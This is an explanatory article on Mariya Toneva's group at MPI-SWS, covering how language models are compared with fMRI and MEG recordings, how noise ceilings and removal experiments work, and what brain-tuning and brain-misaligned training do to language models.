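# Mariya Toneva's group at MPI-SWS: comparing and aligning language models with human brain recordings

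## What does the group do, and how does it compare a language model with a brain?

The Bridging AI and Neuroscience group (BrAIN), led by the computer scientist Mariya Toneva, is part of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany. It compares human brain activity with language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. When a person reads a story in a brain scanner and a language model processes the same story, researchers can use the numbers inside the model to predict part of the person's brain activity, even though nobody designed the models for this. The group measures how good the prediction is, tries to find out what information it depends on, and trains some models on the brain recordings themselves.

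Two months after the group began, Toneva (2022), in *Why do large language models align with human brains*, expressed the hope that AI research and neuroscience would inform each other. Engineers might build better models, since the human brain remains the reference case for understanding complex language. Neuroscientists might gain a model organism for studying language. No other animal has human-like language, so they have no equivalent of the fruit fly or mouse, and Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes using AI models in that role.

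The basic method is older than the group. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) lists a 2008 study by Tom Mitchell and colleagues among the earliest uses of the method. Mitchell's team predicted brain images for 60 nouns from statistics about which words occur together. Mitchell and Leila Wehbe later supervised Toneva's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, in a joint programme in machine learning and neural computation. Toneva then held a fellowship at Princeton, studying the role of episodic memory in understanding language, and moved to Saarbrücken in September 2022.

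In 2025 the European Research Council awarded Toneva a Starting Grant of nearly 1.5 million euros over five years for a project called BrainAlign. According to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (2025), language models have improved mostly by getting bigger, which requires ever more data, computing power and energy, and they still have trouble with such things as human intent. To address this, BrainAlign is meant to make a model's internal processing reflect brain data from people who read and listen to large amounts of everyday language, with the goal of improving long-range understanding. The project also includes plans for new experiments on people, and for methods of inspecting the resulting models so that neuroscientists can learn from them. The group's experiments so far have used fairly small models and mostly existing brain recordings.

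Some of the group's work involves no brain recordings. Toneva and colleagues at other institutions found that when the language model GPT-3 divides a story into events, its boundaries are closer on average to the human consensus than an individual annotator's. The group has also proposed a measure of how similarly two networks represent a single input, and examined what image models retain after retraining for a new task.

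### Two meanings of "alignment"

In the group's papers, brain alignment is how accurately a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same text or speech. This is narrower than the meaning in AI safety, where an aligned model is one whose goals and behaviour match what people want from it. Brain alignment scores don't measure goals, so a model could score highly and still deceive its users.

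Some researchers do connect brain alignment with AI safety. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Mineault and colleagues that brain-aligned models may be safer and more trustworthy. The paper gives this as a reason for interest in brain alignment, but tests linguistic ability rather than safety or trustworthiness. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes Toneva's research as a guide to "more human-aligned AI systems", which could refer to similarity to the brain or to safety.

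### What the scanners record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes after nearby neurons have been active. It divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, 3 millimetres on a side in one dataset the group often uses, and images them all about every two seconds. The blood response peaks roughly six seconds after the word or sound that triggered it, so at two words per second, the response to one word peaks about a dozen words later.

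Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field that neural activity produces outside the skull. It can take a thousand samples a second, but it locates the source only to within centimetres. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, used it to study how people read single words. About 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, a model's representation of the word and the word's length predicted a shared part of the signal at the back of the head, over the visual cortex. By about 200 milliseconds, the model's representation shared predictive information with the word's part of speech instead, and the shared signal was further forward. fMRI blurs these stages together but locates activity much more precisely, and most of the group's experiments use it.

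### From a story to a score

After a person reads a chapter in the scanner, the researchers give the same words to a language model. The model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each word, called the word's representation. BERT, a 2018 model that appears in many of the group's papers, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each list. The researchers also choose how much preceding text or audio the model gets. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, gave text models 20 words of context. Speech models instead get a sliding window of audio, which was 16 seconds long in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025). This is one of the group's papers on brain-tuning, which is further training of a model to predict brain recordings.

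These lists come much more often than the brain images, so the researchers average or filter them down to one list per image. Because the blood response is slow, they then pair each brain image with the lists from several earlier images and use the regression to find which delay suits each voxel. Toneva and Wehbe used four delays, reaching back 8 seconds, and later papers use five or six.

Next comes the encoding model, a separate regression for every voxel. It predicts the voxel's activity *y* as a weighted sum of the model's numbers *Z*. Fitting it means finding the weights *w* that minimise

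‖*y* − *Zw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²

where ‖*y* − *Zw*‖² is the prediction error and λ‖*w*‖² is a penalty on large weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and the penalty is hardly optional. BERT's 768 numbers at four delays make 3,072 weights per voxel, while three quarters of the Harry Potter recording described below supplies only about 900 images to fit them to. Without a penalty, the regression could reproduce those images exactly and predict new ones badly. The strength of the penalty, λ, differs from voxel to voxel, and the researchers choose it by trying out values on parts of the training data.

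Finally, they test the encoding model on a part of the story that they didn't use to fit it. A voxel's alignment is the correlation, ρ, between its predicted and recorded activity, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means a useless one.

A weighted sum can only pick up information that a layer already holds in a simple form. In 2020, Bollu, Toneva and Wehbe tested whether a more flexible regression would find more, replacing the linear model with a small neural network and using recordings from eight people. The difference was not significant when averaged over whole language regions. The network seemed to predict a few small clusters of voxels better, so the linear method may miss something there.

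### How high could the score go?

No voxel gets near a correlation of 1, because much of what a scanner picks up has nothing to do with the story. A raw correlation of 0.3 might be poor for one voxel and close to the best possible for another. The noise ceiling is an estimate of that best possible value. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, use it to define the normalised brain alignment of a brain region:

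B = (1/|V|) Σ ρ_v / NC_v

Here |V| is the number of voxels in the region, ρ_v is the correlation for voxel *v*, and NC_v is that voxel's noise ceiling. The formula divides each correlation by its ceiling, then averages the results.

In an invented region of two voxels, one has a correlation of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.80, and dividing the correlation by the ceiling gives 0.50. The other has a correlation of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.50, which gives 0.60. B is the average of these two ratios, 0.55. The raw correlations average only 0.35, and they rank the two voxels in the opposite order.

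Much therefore depends on the ceiling, which researchers have to estimate. One method is to have the same person hear the same story several times. Whatever recurs in the recordings must come from the story, and the rest counts as noise. Moussa and colleagues did this and kept only voxels with a ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person. When there are too few repeats, researchers can predict one person's brain activity from other people's. Oota and colleagues did this with six participants, predicting each person's activity from groups of the others.

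Both methods are less reliable than the formula makes them look. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically what the common estimators measure and checked the results on simulated and real recordings. Repeats within one person give a sound estimate if the person responds the same way each time. If the response changes, for example because the story has become familiar, the estimate tends to be too low, though the error shrinks with more repeats. Comparisons across people are less reliable because brains differ in how they express the same signal, and the available methods give only a lower bound. That may explain why encoding models regularly score above the supposed maximum. Bollu, Toneva and Wehbe had the same problem in 2020 and concluded that their ceiling was a poor estimate.

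A ceiling that is too low makes B too high. If the second invented voxel had a ceiling of 0.60, B would fall from 0.55 to 0.50. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise giving an interval from the raw score to the normalised one. For the two voxels, that interval is wide, from 0.35 to 0.55. They also point out that explained variance and correlation can be confused. If the story accounts for 36% of a voxel's variance, the best possible correlation is 0.6, the square root of 0.36, and dividing by 0.36 instead would greatly inflate the score. Moussa and colleagues describe their ceiling as an estimate of explainable variance, so anyone comparing their values with another laboratory's should check whether each denominator is a variance or a correlation. Maier and colleagues tested pictures and a television episode and say they did not examine language,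 so the size of the error for story data is unknown.

Most of the group's conclusions come from comparing two models on the same voxels of the same people. In these comparisons, a wrong ceiling changes how much a voxel counts in the average, but not which model predicts that voxel better. Scores from different papers are harder to compare because they are not all calculated the same way. Merlin and Toneva report plain correlations from a model's last layer, while the 2025 brain-tuning paper averages normalised scores over the upper-middle layers.

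### The recordings

Older studies of language in the brain often used single words or short made-up sentences. LeBel and colleagues argue in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* that such material lacks the context ordinary understanding depends on, and that results from it may not apply to real language. Toneva's group uses whole stories from two main sources.

| Recording | People | Material | Amount per person |
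|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, fMRI | 8 | One chapter, read word by word | About 45 minutes; 1,211 images |
| Harry Potter, MEG | 3 in the 2019 study | The same chapter | 5,176 words, 306 sensors |
| Moth Radio Hour, reading and listening, fMRI | 6 | The same 11 stories in both forms | 4,028 images in each form, about 2¼ hours |
| Moth Radio Hour, listening only, fMRI | 8 | 27 stories | 6.4 hours; 11,543 images |

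The Harry Potter data come from *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions* (Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues, 2014), which used brain scans to identify which of two passages a person was reading with 74% accuracy. Participants read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* one word at a time, with each word shown for half a second. This makes the timing of each word precise, but people don't normally read novels this way. Each participant read the chapter only once, so a noise ceiling for these data has to be estimated from other participants' recordings.

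*The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening* describes an experiment that presented stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a programme in which people tell true stories from their lives to a live audience, as both text and audio. In the reading sessions, each word stayed on the screen for exactly as long as the speaker had taken to say it. The test story ran twice in each form. Because the words and timing match, a difference in brain recordings between reading and listening cannot come from the story itself.

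Six or eight people is a small sample by the standards of psychology. The studies collect a lot of data from each of a few people because each encoding model is fitted to one voxel in one person. Most of the findings therefore come from this small group and a narrow set of English stories.

### The 2019 study

Toneva and Wehbe's 2019 paper, written at Carnegie Mellon, set the pattern for later work by using brain recordings to learn about four language models of the time: ELMo, USE, BERT and Transformer-XL. Until then, researchers had mostly used language models to learn about the brain.

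They scored their predictions with a two-way comparison instead of normalised correlation. They took a stretch of 20 real brain images and two predicted stretches, one for the same passage and one for a random other passage, and counted how often the correct prediction was closer to the real images. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. They needed 20 images at a time because a single image is so noisy that the result would be near chance.

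The middle layers of ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted brain activity best once the model had more than 15 words of context. Only Transformer-XL, which was designed for long texts, kept improving as the context grew. Representations of single words mainly predicted regions that also respond to isolated words, while predicting regions that respond only to connected text required representations of the last ten words.

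Toneva and Wehbe then altered BERT's attention, the mechanism in each layer that sets how much every other word contributes to the representation of the current one. BERT learns these contributions in training. Toneva and Wehbe overwrote them in one layer at a time, so that all words counted equally. The predictions got worse in most of the deeper layers, but in layers 1 to 6 they improved for contexts of up to 25 words, which the researchers had not expected.

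They also tested whether the change helped BERT with language, using 13 tests of grammatical agreement. The model has to prefer, for instance, "is" to "are" after "the game that the guard hates". Altered versions significantly beat the original on eight tests and matched it on four. Altering layer 2 raised accuracy on agreement across a prepositional phrase from 85% to 93%. As a check, they altered layer 11, where the change hurt brain prediction the most, and that version did no better than the original on 12 of the 13 tests.

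The eight wins come from taking the best score on each test among three altered models, with the change in layer 1, 2 or 6. The most successful single version, with the change in layer 6, scored above the original on seven tests and below it on four. The scoring method is also lenient. Karamolegkou and colleagues regard this kind of matching as less conservative than other measures, and cite a comparison in which it alone gave positive results. The study found a promising coincidence between brain prediction and grammar in one small model. It could not show that the closer match to the brain caused the better grammar, since the change to attention may have produced both. In the same year, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe tried a more direct intervention by training BERT on brain recordings, an early form of brain-tuning.

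## Why do language models predict brain activity at all?

BERT learned only from written text, yet its representations predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to stories. The alignment score can't show why, because the 768 numbers that represent a word can reflect its length, meaning and grammatical role all at once. The regression uses any information that improves its predictions, including properties that only correlate with the sounds.

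The group's main strategy is to remove one kind of information from a model and measure how much the model's alignment with brain recordings drops. Oota and colleagues call this a direct approach. The indirect alternative is to check whether models that do better on a language task also predict brain activity better. Models that differ on one task usually differ in many other ways, so that comparison can't isolate a cause.

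### Removing information and measuring the loss

Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022) devised the technique in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals aspects of meaning composition*, and later papers adapted it. To remove the number of letters, for example, researchers count the letters in the words that a person read or heard during each brain image. They fit a ridge regression that predicts the model's numbers *W* from the letter counts *L*, then subtract its predictions:

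*r* = *W* − *Lθ*

Here *θ* holds the fitted weights, and *r* is the residual, the part of the representation that letter counts can't predict. Suppose one of BERT's numbers rises by 0.02 on average for each extra letter. For an image with ten more letters than average, the method subtracts 0.2 from that number. After doing this for all 768 numbers, the researchers fit a new encoding model to the residuals and test how well it predicts brain activity.

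Information about letters may survive this in a nonlinear form, but the encoding model is also linear and can make little use of it.

Moussa and colleagues express the loss as a percentage:

R = 100 (B_o − B_r) / B_o

B_o is the original alignment and B_r is the alignment of the residuals. For example, if removing letter counts lowers a hypothetical model's alignment from 0.50 to 0.35, R is 30, meaning that 30% of the alignment depended on the number of letters or on something that varies with it.

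A stretch of a story with more letters also tends to have more words and more phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, so removing one of these features removes part of the others. Two overlapping features might each have an R of 30 but an R of only 35 when removed together. R also depends on the starting alignment. A fall from 0.10 to 0.02 gives an R of 80, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 gives an R of only 20, although the second model lost more alignment.

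### Sound and word length

Oota and colleagues used this method on brain recordings from six people who had both read and listened to the same Moth Radio Hour stories. They tested three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two speech models (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper). They removed low-level features from each model. These are properties of the input that carry no meaning themselves, such as letter counts, sound frequencies and the movement of shapes on the screen.

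Text and speech models showed almost opposite results. Text models lost nearly all their alignment with the early auditory cortex but kept most of it in the late language regions, the temporal, parietal and frontal areas that support meaning in both reading and listening. Removing letter counts from BERT reduced its alignment during reading by 80–100% in early visual regions and by at most 20% in late language regions. Speech models kept a significant part of their alignment with the auditory cortex, but their alignment with the late language regions fell to chance. Giving them up to 64 seconds of audio at a time instead of 2 made no difference. The researchers concluded that the speech models lacked the information about meaning that the late language regions use.

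That conclusion may go a little too far, because some of the "low-level" features are very detailed. One records which of 858 possible pairs of adjacent phonemes occur in each two-second stretch, which comes close to identifying the short words a person heard. When Oota and colleagues removed this feature from BERT, a text-only model, alignment in late language regions fell by 20–40%, which they attribute to short words. Some of the speech models' loss of alignment may also come from losing information about words. But text models kept most of their alignment in these regions after the same removals, so they must have had something the speech models lacked. The finding covers two small speech models, the newer from 2022, and may not hold for current ones. Moussa and colleagues later tried to add the missing semantics through brain-tuning.

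In the 2026 essay on model organisms, Toneva uses the auditory cortex as a cautionary example. Longer written words usually have more sounds, so a model that tracks letters can predict a brain region that tracks sounds. Toneva describes an experiment in which the group located and disrupted a text model's knowledge of word length, and the model's ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished". Toneva doesn't name the paper, but the closest match appears to be the one by Oota and colleagues, where word length seems to have had a smaller effect. Removing the number of letters reduced the alignment with early auditory cortex by more than 30%, and removing the number of words reduced it by more than 25%. Oota and colleagues attribute almost all of the text models' alignment there to low-level textual features as a group. Word length therefore explains much of the alignment, but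 probably not all of it.

Toneva adds that the group caught this only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In less familiar regions, a similar coincidence could be mistaken for a discovery. The risk extends to regions that researchers associate with meaning. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) found that word rate, or how fast the words arrive, predicted activity strongly in the auditory cortex and moderately well in the language network. The study then removed the effect of word rate and tested surprisal, −log P(word | context), which is high when a word is unexpected. Surprisal still predicted the language network better than the auditory network, but the effect was modest. A good score in a language region is therefore weak evidence about meaning unless the analysis controls for word rate.

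### Grammar

Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, asked how much of the alignment depends on grammar. They used recordings of 18 people listening to a single story of 8,267 words and removed six properties of its sentences:

- the length of the sentence
- the depth of its syntactic tree, a diagram of how phrases nest inside one another
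- its top constituents, the largest phrases in it and their order
- the tense of the main verb
- whether the subject is singular or plural
- whether the object is singular or plural

To check that the removal worked, they trained a simple classifier to predict each property from BERT's representations. Its average accuracy on tense fell from 88% to 46%. Removing any one of the six properties significantly reduced alignment with brain recordings in every layer, and GPT-2 gave similar results. Removing a made-up property with random values had no significant effect on alignment.

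This control is weaker than it looks, because the random values seem to have changed from word to word, while most of the real labels stayed the same throughout a sentence. fMRI signals also change slowly, so removing almost any slowly changing quantity might reduce alignment. Shuffling the real labels between sentences would have been a stricter test. Removing one property could also remove some information about another. The classifier was only 71% accurate on subject number after object number was removed, compared with 87% after sentence length was removed.

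The study also examined why BERT's middle layers predict brain activity best, although tests of what each layer contains had suggested that the deepest layers hold the highest-level information. For each property, the researchers measured how much worse the classifier did after the removal and how much brain alignment fell, then correlated the two across layers. The correlation was 0.45 for top constituents, 0.44 for tree depth, and at most 0.26 for the other four properties. The researchers take this as evidence that syntax is responsible for the peak in the middle layers, but with only 12 layers, a correlation of 0.45 is suggestive at best.

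Removing all six properties together still left substantial alignment. These grammatical properties seem to contribute, but something else must explain most of the alignment.

### Next-word prediction

One obvious possible explanation is the task that the models learn, which is to predict the next word. Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the brain also does this continually. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain and found that the signals contained information about words the person had not yet heard. A year earlier, Schrimpf and colleagues had found that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

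Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to separate next-word prediction from other influences, using three versions of GPT-2 and brain recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They trained the model further on next-word prediction (stimulus-tuning), using three quarters of the chapter and keeping the remaining quarter for testing. They also scrambled the words within each 20-word passage before giving it to the model. Scrambling disrupts both next-word prediction and the meaning of whole phrases, but keeps the words the same.

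They then compared how much scrambling hurt each model:

(tuned − tuned scrambled) − (baseline − baseline scrambled)

Suppose that scrambling lowers the baseline model's alignment from 0.20 to 0.15 and the tuned model's from 0.23 to 0.15. The losses are 0.05 and 0.08, a difference of 0.03. Individual words can't explain this difference, since scrambling doesn't change them. To rule out next-word prediction as well, Merlin and Toneva chose a point in the tuning at which scrambling worsened both models' next-word prediction by about the same amount. The remaining difference should come from something else, perhaps information that spans several words.

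In all three versions of GPT-2, a positive difference remained in two regions: the inferior frontal gyrus, which other studies link to syntax, and the angular gyrus, which they link to the structure of events. But the statistical support is weak, since the result for the inferior frontal gyrus (p = 0.027) was no longer significant after correction for the number of regions tested. The subtraction also assumes that alignment rises linearly with next-word prediction. In the study's data the two correlated at 0.61, so one accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other. The effect also shrank as the models got larger, so it is hard to know whether it holds for today's far larger ones.

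In the same study, the tuned model with scrambled input still predicted words better than the original model did with normal input, but it predicted brain activity worse. So better word prediction is not enough to improve brain alignment, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either. In *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2023), Aw and Toneva trained models to summarise stories, and the models' alignment improved, more for characters' names than for other narrative features. Merlin and Toneva point out that the models' next-word prediction had not improved.

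Other groups have found similar gaps. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which also used the *Harry Potter* recordings, identified the words that mattered most for each task and masked them. Alignment fell substantially, but in a different pattern from next-word prediction. Schönmann and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), offer another explanation for brain signals that seem to anticipate a word. Neighbouring words in a story are statistically related, so a response to the current word carries some information about the next one even if the brain is predicting nothing.

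All of these models had originally learned language by predicting missing or upcoming words or sounds, so the training task may still give them brain-like representations. That would not show that the brain learns the same way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Antonello and Huth's caution that the features which predict brain activity may be a by-product of next-word prediction. A model has to learn a great deal about language to predict words, and the brain might need the same knowledge for other reasons. The view that alignment simply measures prediction shared by models and brains now looks hard to defend, but whether prediction plays some part in alignment remains open.

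### Words and combinations of words

"Harry throws the broom" and "the broom throws Harry" contain the same words but mean different things. Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe use the term "supra-word meaning" for the part of meaning that goes beyond the individual words. To isolate it, they took a language model's representation of words in context and removed everything predictable from the individual words. What remained still predicted fMRI recordings in the front and back of the temporal lobe, regions that also process the meanings of single words.

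They could not detect combined meaning in MEG. They interpret this to mean that the brain maintains it by some means other than neurons firing in synchrony, which MEG depends on. If so, a study that relies on MEG alone could miss a central part of language comprehension. The signal may instead have been present but too faint to detect. MEG recordings from a single reading are very noisy, a problem Toneva had worked on with Ravishankar and Wehbe in 2021. The negative MEG result is therefore much weaker evidence than the positive fMRI result.

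Most of the alignment may still come from single words. Merlin and Toneva cite a 2023 study by Kauf and colleagues in which changes to the meaning of sentences affected alignment more than changes to their syntax. According to the study's title, the content of words, "not syntactic structure", is the main contributor. Merlin and Toneva's results fit this, since their scrambled models still predicted activity in language regions well.

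This finding and the one about grammar can both be true because the studies measured different things. Oota, Gupta and Toneva found that syntax best matched how alignment rose and fell from layer to layer, while Kauf and colleagues asked what accounts for its overall level. Word meaning could account for most of the alignment in every layer, and syntax for some of the difference between layers. That is the most plausible reading of the present evidence, with supra-word meaning making a smaller contribution in particular regions.

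Some recent work looks for a more general explanation than any one linguistic property. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* attributes alignment to abstraction, in which a model turns its raw input into more general representations. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer, roughly the number of independent directions in which its representations vary, and found that it was linked to alignment during conversation. Earlier research had found a similar link when people only listen. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports that a limited number of combinations of a model's many internal values is enough to capture its linear match with the brain. These accounts are compatible with the removal studies. A layer with a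 richer representation may predict the brain better because it holds more of the relevant information about words, but a correlation across layers can't show which information that is.

### From shared information to shared mechanism

Even if we knew all the information behind the alignment between a model and a brain, that would not show that they process language in the same way. Two people can get the same answer to a sum by different methods, and one person's answer would still predict the other's. Toneva similarly argues in the 2026 essay that a model can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with shared mechanisms.

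Removal experiments partly answer this objection. They can rule out explanations, as they did for the idea that text models had learned how the auditory cortex handles sound. They can also show that a prediction relies on a certain kind of information, or on something correlated with it. But the information is removed after the model has finished its computation, so the experiment can't show how the model arrived at it. Scrambling the input does change what the model computes, but it changes many things at once. None of these studies involved intervening in the brain.

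A single language model can predict activity across large parts of a person's cortex, but this doesn't show that all these areas process a story alike. In *Same cause; different effect in the brain* (2022), Toneva, Williams and colleagues proposed a method for testing whether a stimulus affects two areas in the same way. They tried it on simulated data and two fMRI datasets, and their conclusions from the two datasets agreed closely.

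Researchers are now trying to make the model's side of the comparison easier to interpret. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, note a common criticism that the field explains one black box with another. Their encoding models use sparse features, which are easier to label because each is active for only a small share of inputs. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing encoding models with and without particular properties of meaning, using recordings of seven people listening to Moth stories. Both methods can let researchers identify more precisely what information a model and a brain have in common. To find out whether the model and the brain use that information in the same way, researchers would have to disrupt a specific process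 inside the model, predict how a corresponding disruption would change a person's brain activity, and test that prediction on people.

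## Does making a model more or less brain-like change how well it handles language?

Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, trained BERT further on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*. This made BERT better at predicting brain activity but hardly changed its results on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. In a version trained on MEG, 11 of 13 scores moved by half a point or less, and the other two rose by more.

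Five years later the group tried again with speech models, which had more room to improve because they seemed to lack the information about meaning that late language regions use.

### Training a model on brain recordings

Moussa and colleagues started from Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, which turns audio into representations. Each has about 90 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

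Brain-tuning resembles fitting an encoding model, except that the speech model changes too. The model processes a 16-second window of a story and computes a representation *o* for each short slice of sound. A pooling layer averages these *N* representations into one. A linear head, which is a set of weights *W*, then turns the average into a prediction for all the chosen voxels at once:

*ŷ* = *W* · (1/*N*) Σ *o*ᵢ

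Training reduces the squared error ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖², where *y* is the recorded activity. It adjusts the head and the model's 12 main layers, but not the first stage, which extracts features from the raw sound.

Moussa and colleagues tuned the models on reliable voxels from both the late language regions and the auditory cortex. They suspect that without the auditory voxels the models would have become worse at handling speech, but they didn't test this. Because the number of reliable voxels differs from person to person, they tuned a separate copy of each model for each participant. They trained on 24 of the 27 Moth stories, used two to decide when to stop, and kept one for testing. All 27 stories amount to less than 0.7% of the audio that Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT originally learned from.

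### What the controls rule out

Any further training changes a model, so an improvement might have nothing to do with the brain. To check this, Moussa and colleagues repeated the tuning with shuffled blocks of brain images, pairing each stretch of audio with the response to a different one. These targets look like real fMRI but carry no information about the story. The resulting model's brain alignment fell well below that of the original model, and it generally did worse on language tasks. This suggests that training on a demanding new task is not enough to produce the improvement.

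To test whether any detailed description of the audio would have worked as a target, Moussa and colleagues replaced the scans with the representations that Whisper Medium, a speech model with 800 million parameters, computes for the same stories. This also reduced alignment, but results on language tasks matched or beat those of the original models.

They ran two more controls on Wav2vec2.0 alone. Continuing its original training on the stories' audio made almost no difference to its performance on the language tasks, so exposure to the stories can't explain the gains. They also tuned it on representations from two text models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2, mainly to find out which tasks benefit from the information those models encode.

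### More brain-like, and better at some tasks

Brain-tuning raised alignment with the late language regions by about 30% in Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper showed no significant gain there, and no model improved in the primary auditory regions. In all three models, however, alignment with the late language regions depended less on low-level features after tuning. In a comparison on three participants, the tuned HuBERT aligned nearly as well as an untuned version with 320 million parameters.

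Brain-tuned models improved on the downstream tasks of recognizing speech, identifying phonemes and single words, classifying sentences, and working out which of 46 actions a spoken request calls for. On emotion recognition, which depends heavily on tone of voice, one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. All scores except those for speech recognition are averages over a model's layers, so a gain in them could mean that more layers contain the useful information, even if the best layer is no better than before.

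Moussa and colleagues conclude that the models understand meaning better, but the evidence is mixed. The largest gains came in identifying phonemes and in classifying sentences from a speech corpus by the sounds and dialects they were meant to cover. Neither task seems to test meaning. Moussa and colleagues argue that both benefit from semantics because tuning on text models also improved them. But text models also contain information about spelling, which can be used to predict many of a word's phonemes. The 46-action task is more convincing, although earlier research found that speech models can do such tasks using sound alone.

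A separate test on 2,000 words supports the conclusion more directly. It measured how far a model places each word from words that sound similar and from words with similar meanings. "Divine", for example, sounds like "divide" but is closer in meaning to "god". Speech models normally place words that sound alike much closer together than words with similar meanings. This bias toward sound weakened in the late layers of the brain-tuned models, but not in those of the original models.

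The fMRI scans may not have supplied anything unique. On the two tasks with the largest gains, tuning on Llama 2's representations produced slightly better results than brain-tuning, and those representations cost far less to obtain than hours of fMRI.

Brain-tuning substantially improved Whisper's results on downstream tasks, even though it did not significantly increase the model's alignment with the late language regions. So a model can benefit from training on brain data without a higher alignment score. Whisper's starting point was low, however, since the untuned encoder often did little better than guessing. The benefits of brain-tuning also shrank as the models got larger and as the amount of brain data fell. These experiments don't show whether brain-tuning would help a large current model, or how much data that would take.

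### Sarcasm in sitcoms

Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, applied the method to video. They used brain recordings of six people watching the sitcom *Friends* to tune TVLT, another model of about 90 million parameters. TVLT processes pictures and sound together. They targeted the superior temporal sulcus, a region on the side of the brain that responds to social interaction. Three seasons provided 68,063 brain images, or about 28 hours of recording.

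Even so, the signal was weak. Policzer and colleagues had to lower the reliability threshold to 0.25, from 0.4 in the speech study, because some participants would otherwise have had no voxels in the region. The lower threshold left between 100 and 700 voxels per person, compared with at least 30,000 for the speech models.

Alignment rose significantly in both parts of the target region and in one of two neighbouring regions. The tuned models also got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, and the improvement remained when Policzer and colleagues excluded clips from *Friends*. The models were no better overall at recognising sentiment or emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera.

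Further training on the same episodes without brain data did not produce these gains. But the study had no controls that used shuffled scans or a different brain region. The sarcasm result might therefore come from the social information in the superior temporal sulcus, or from something that many other regions would also have supplied. This was a small workshop study, and its result so far applies only to sitcoms.

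### Making a model less brain-like

Adding brain data during training can't show whether a model needs what it already shares with the brain. To test this, Merlin and Toneva's *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* trained brain-misaligned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which predict brain activity badly but still model language well.

Each model had two heads, one for ordinary language modelling and one for predicting activity in voxels in the brain's language regions. Normally, training uses the gradient of a head's error to adjust both the head and the model so that the error shrinks. Merlin and Toneva placed a gradient reversal layer between the brain head and the model to flip the gradient's sign before it reaches the model. The head still learns to predict brain activity, while the model changes in ways that make the prediction worse. As the head learns to use whatever information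 remains, training removes that too.

The total loss was

L = 0.1 · L_lm + 10 · L_ba

L_lm is the usual penalty for predicting words badly, which preserves the model's language ability. L_ba is minus the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over voxels. The square matters because a correlation of −0.3 reveals as much about the brain as one of 0.3, so hiding this information requires pushing the correlation towards zero.

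This kind of training can damage a model regardless of what it removes. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a comparison model, which they call brain-preserving, with the same reversal and the same language training. They shuffled the order of the brain images for this model, so it had no real link between text and brain to unlearn.

They compared two models only if the misaligned one had significantly lower brain alignment and the two did not differ significantly in language modelling. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, the models for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

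### Counting wins

Merlin and Toneva tested the models on more than 200 datasets from a benchmark called Holmes. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on the model's representations to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a verb agrees with its subject. They trained each classifier six times with different random starting points. They counted a model as winning on a dataset only if its scores were significantly higher than the other model's in a t-test.

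Each participant has one pair of models for each part of the text that Merlin and Toneva held out. Suppose that, on one dataset, the brain-preserving model wins in two of four pairs, the misaligned model wins in one, and the last pair shows no clear difference. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.25. A model's win rate is the average of its scores over datasets and participants.

Win rates count a narrow win the same as a large one. Merlin and Toneva report them only in bar charts, with p-values for the differences, so readers can see how often one model did better but not how much ability the other had lost.

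| Model and recordings | Participants with significantly lower alignment | Brain-preserving versus misaligned, all tasks | Brain-tuned versus original, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | 7 of 8 | Preserving ahead, p < 0.001 | No significant difference reported |
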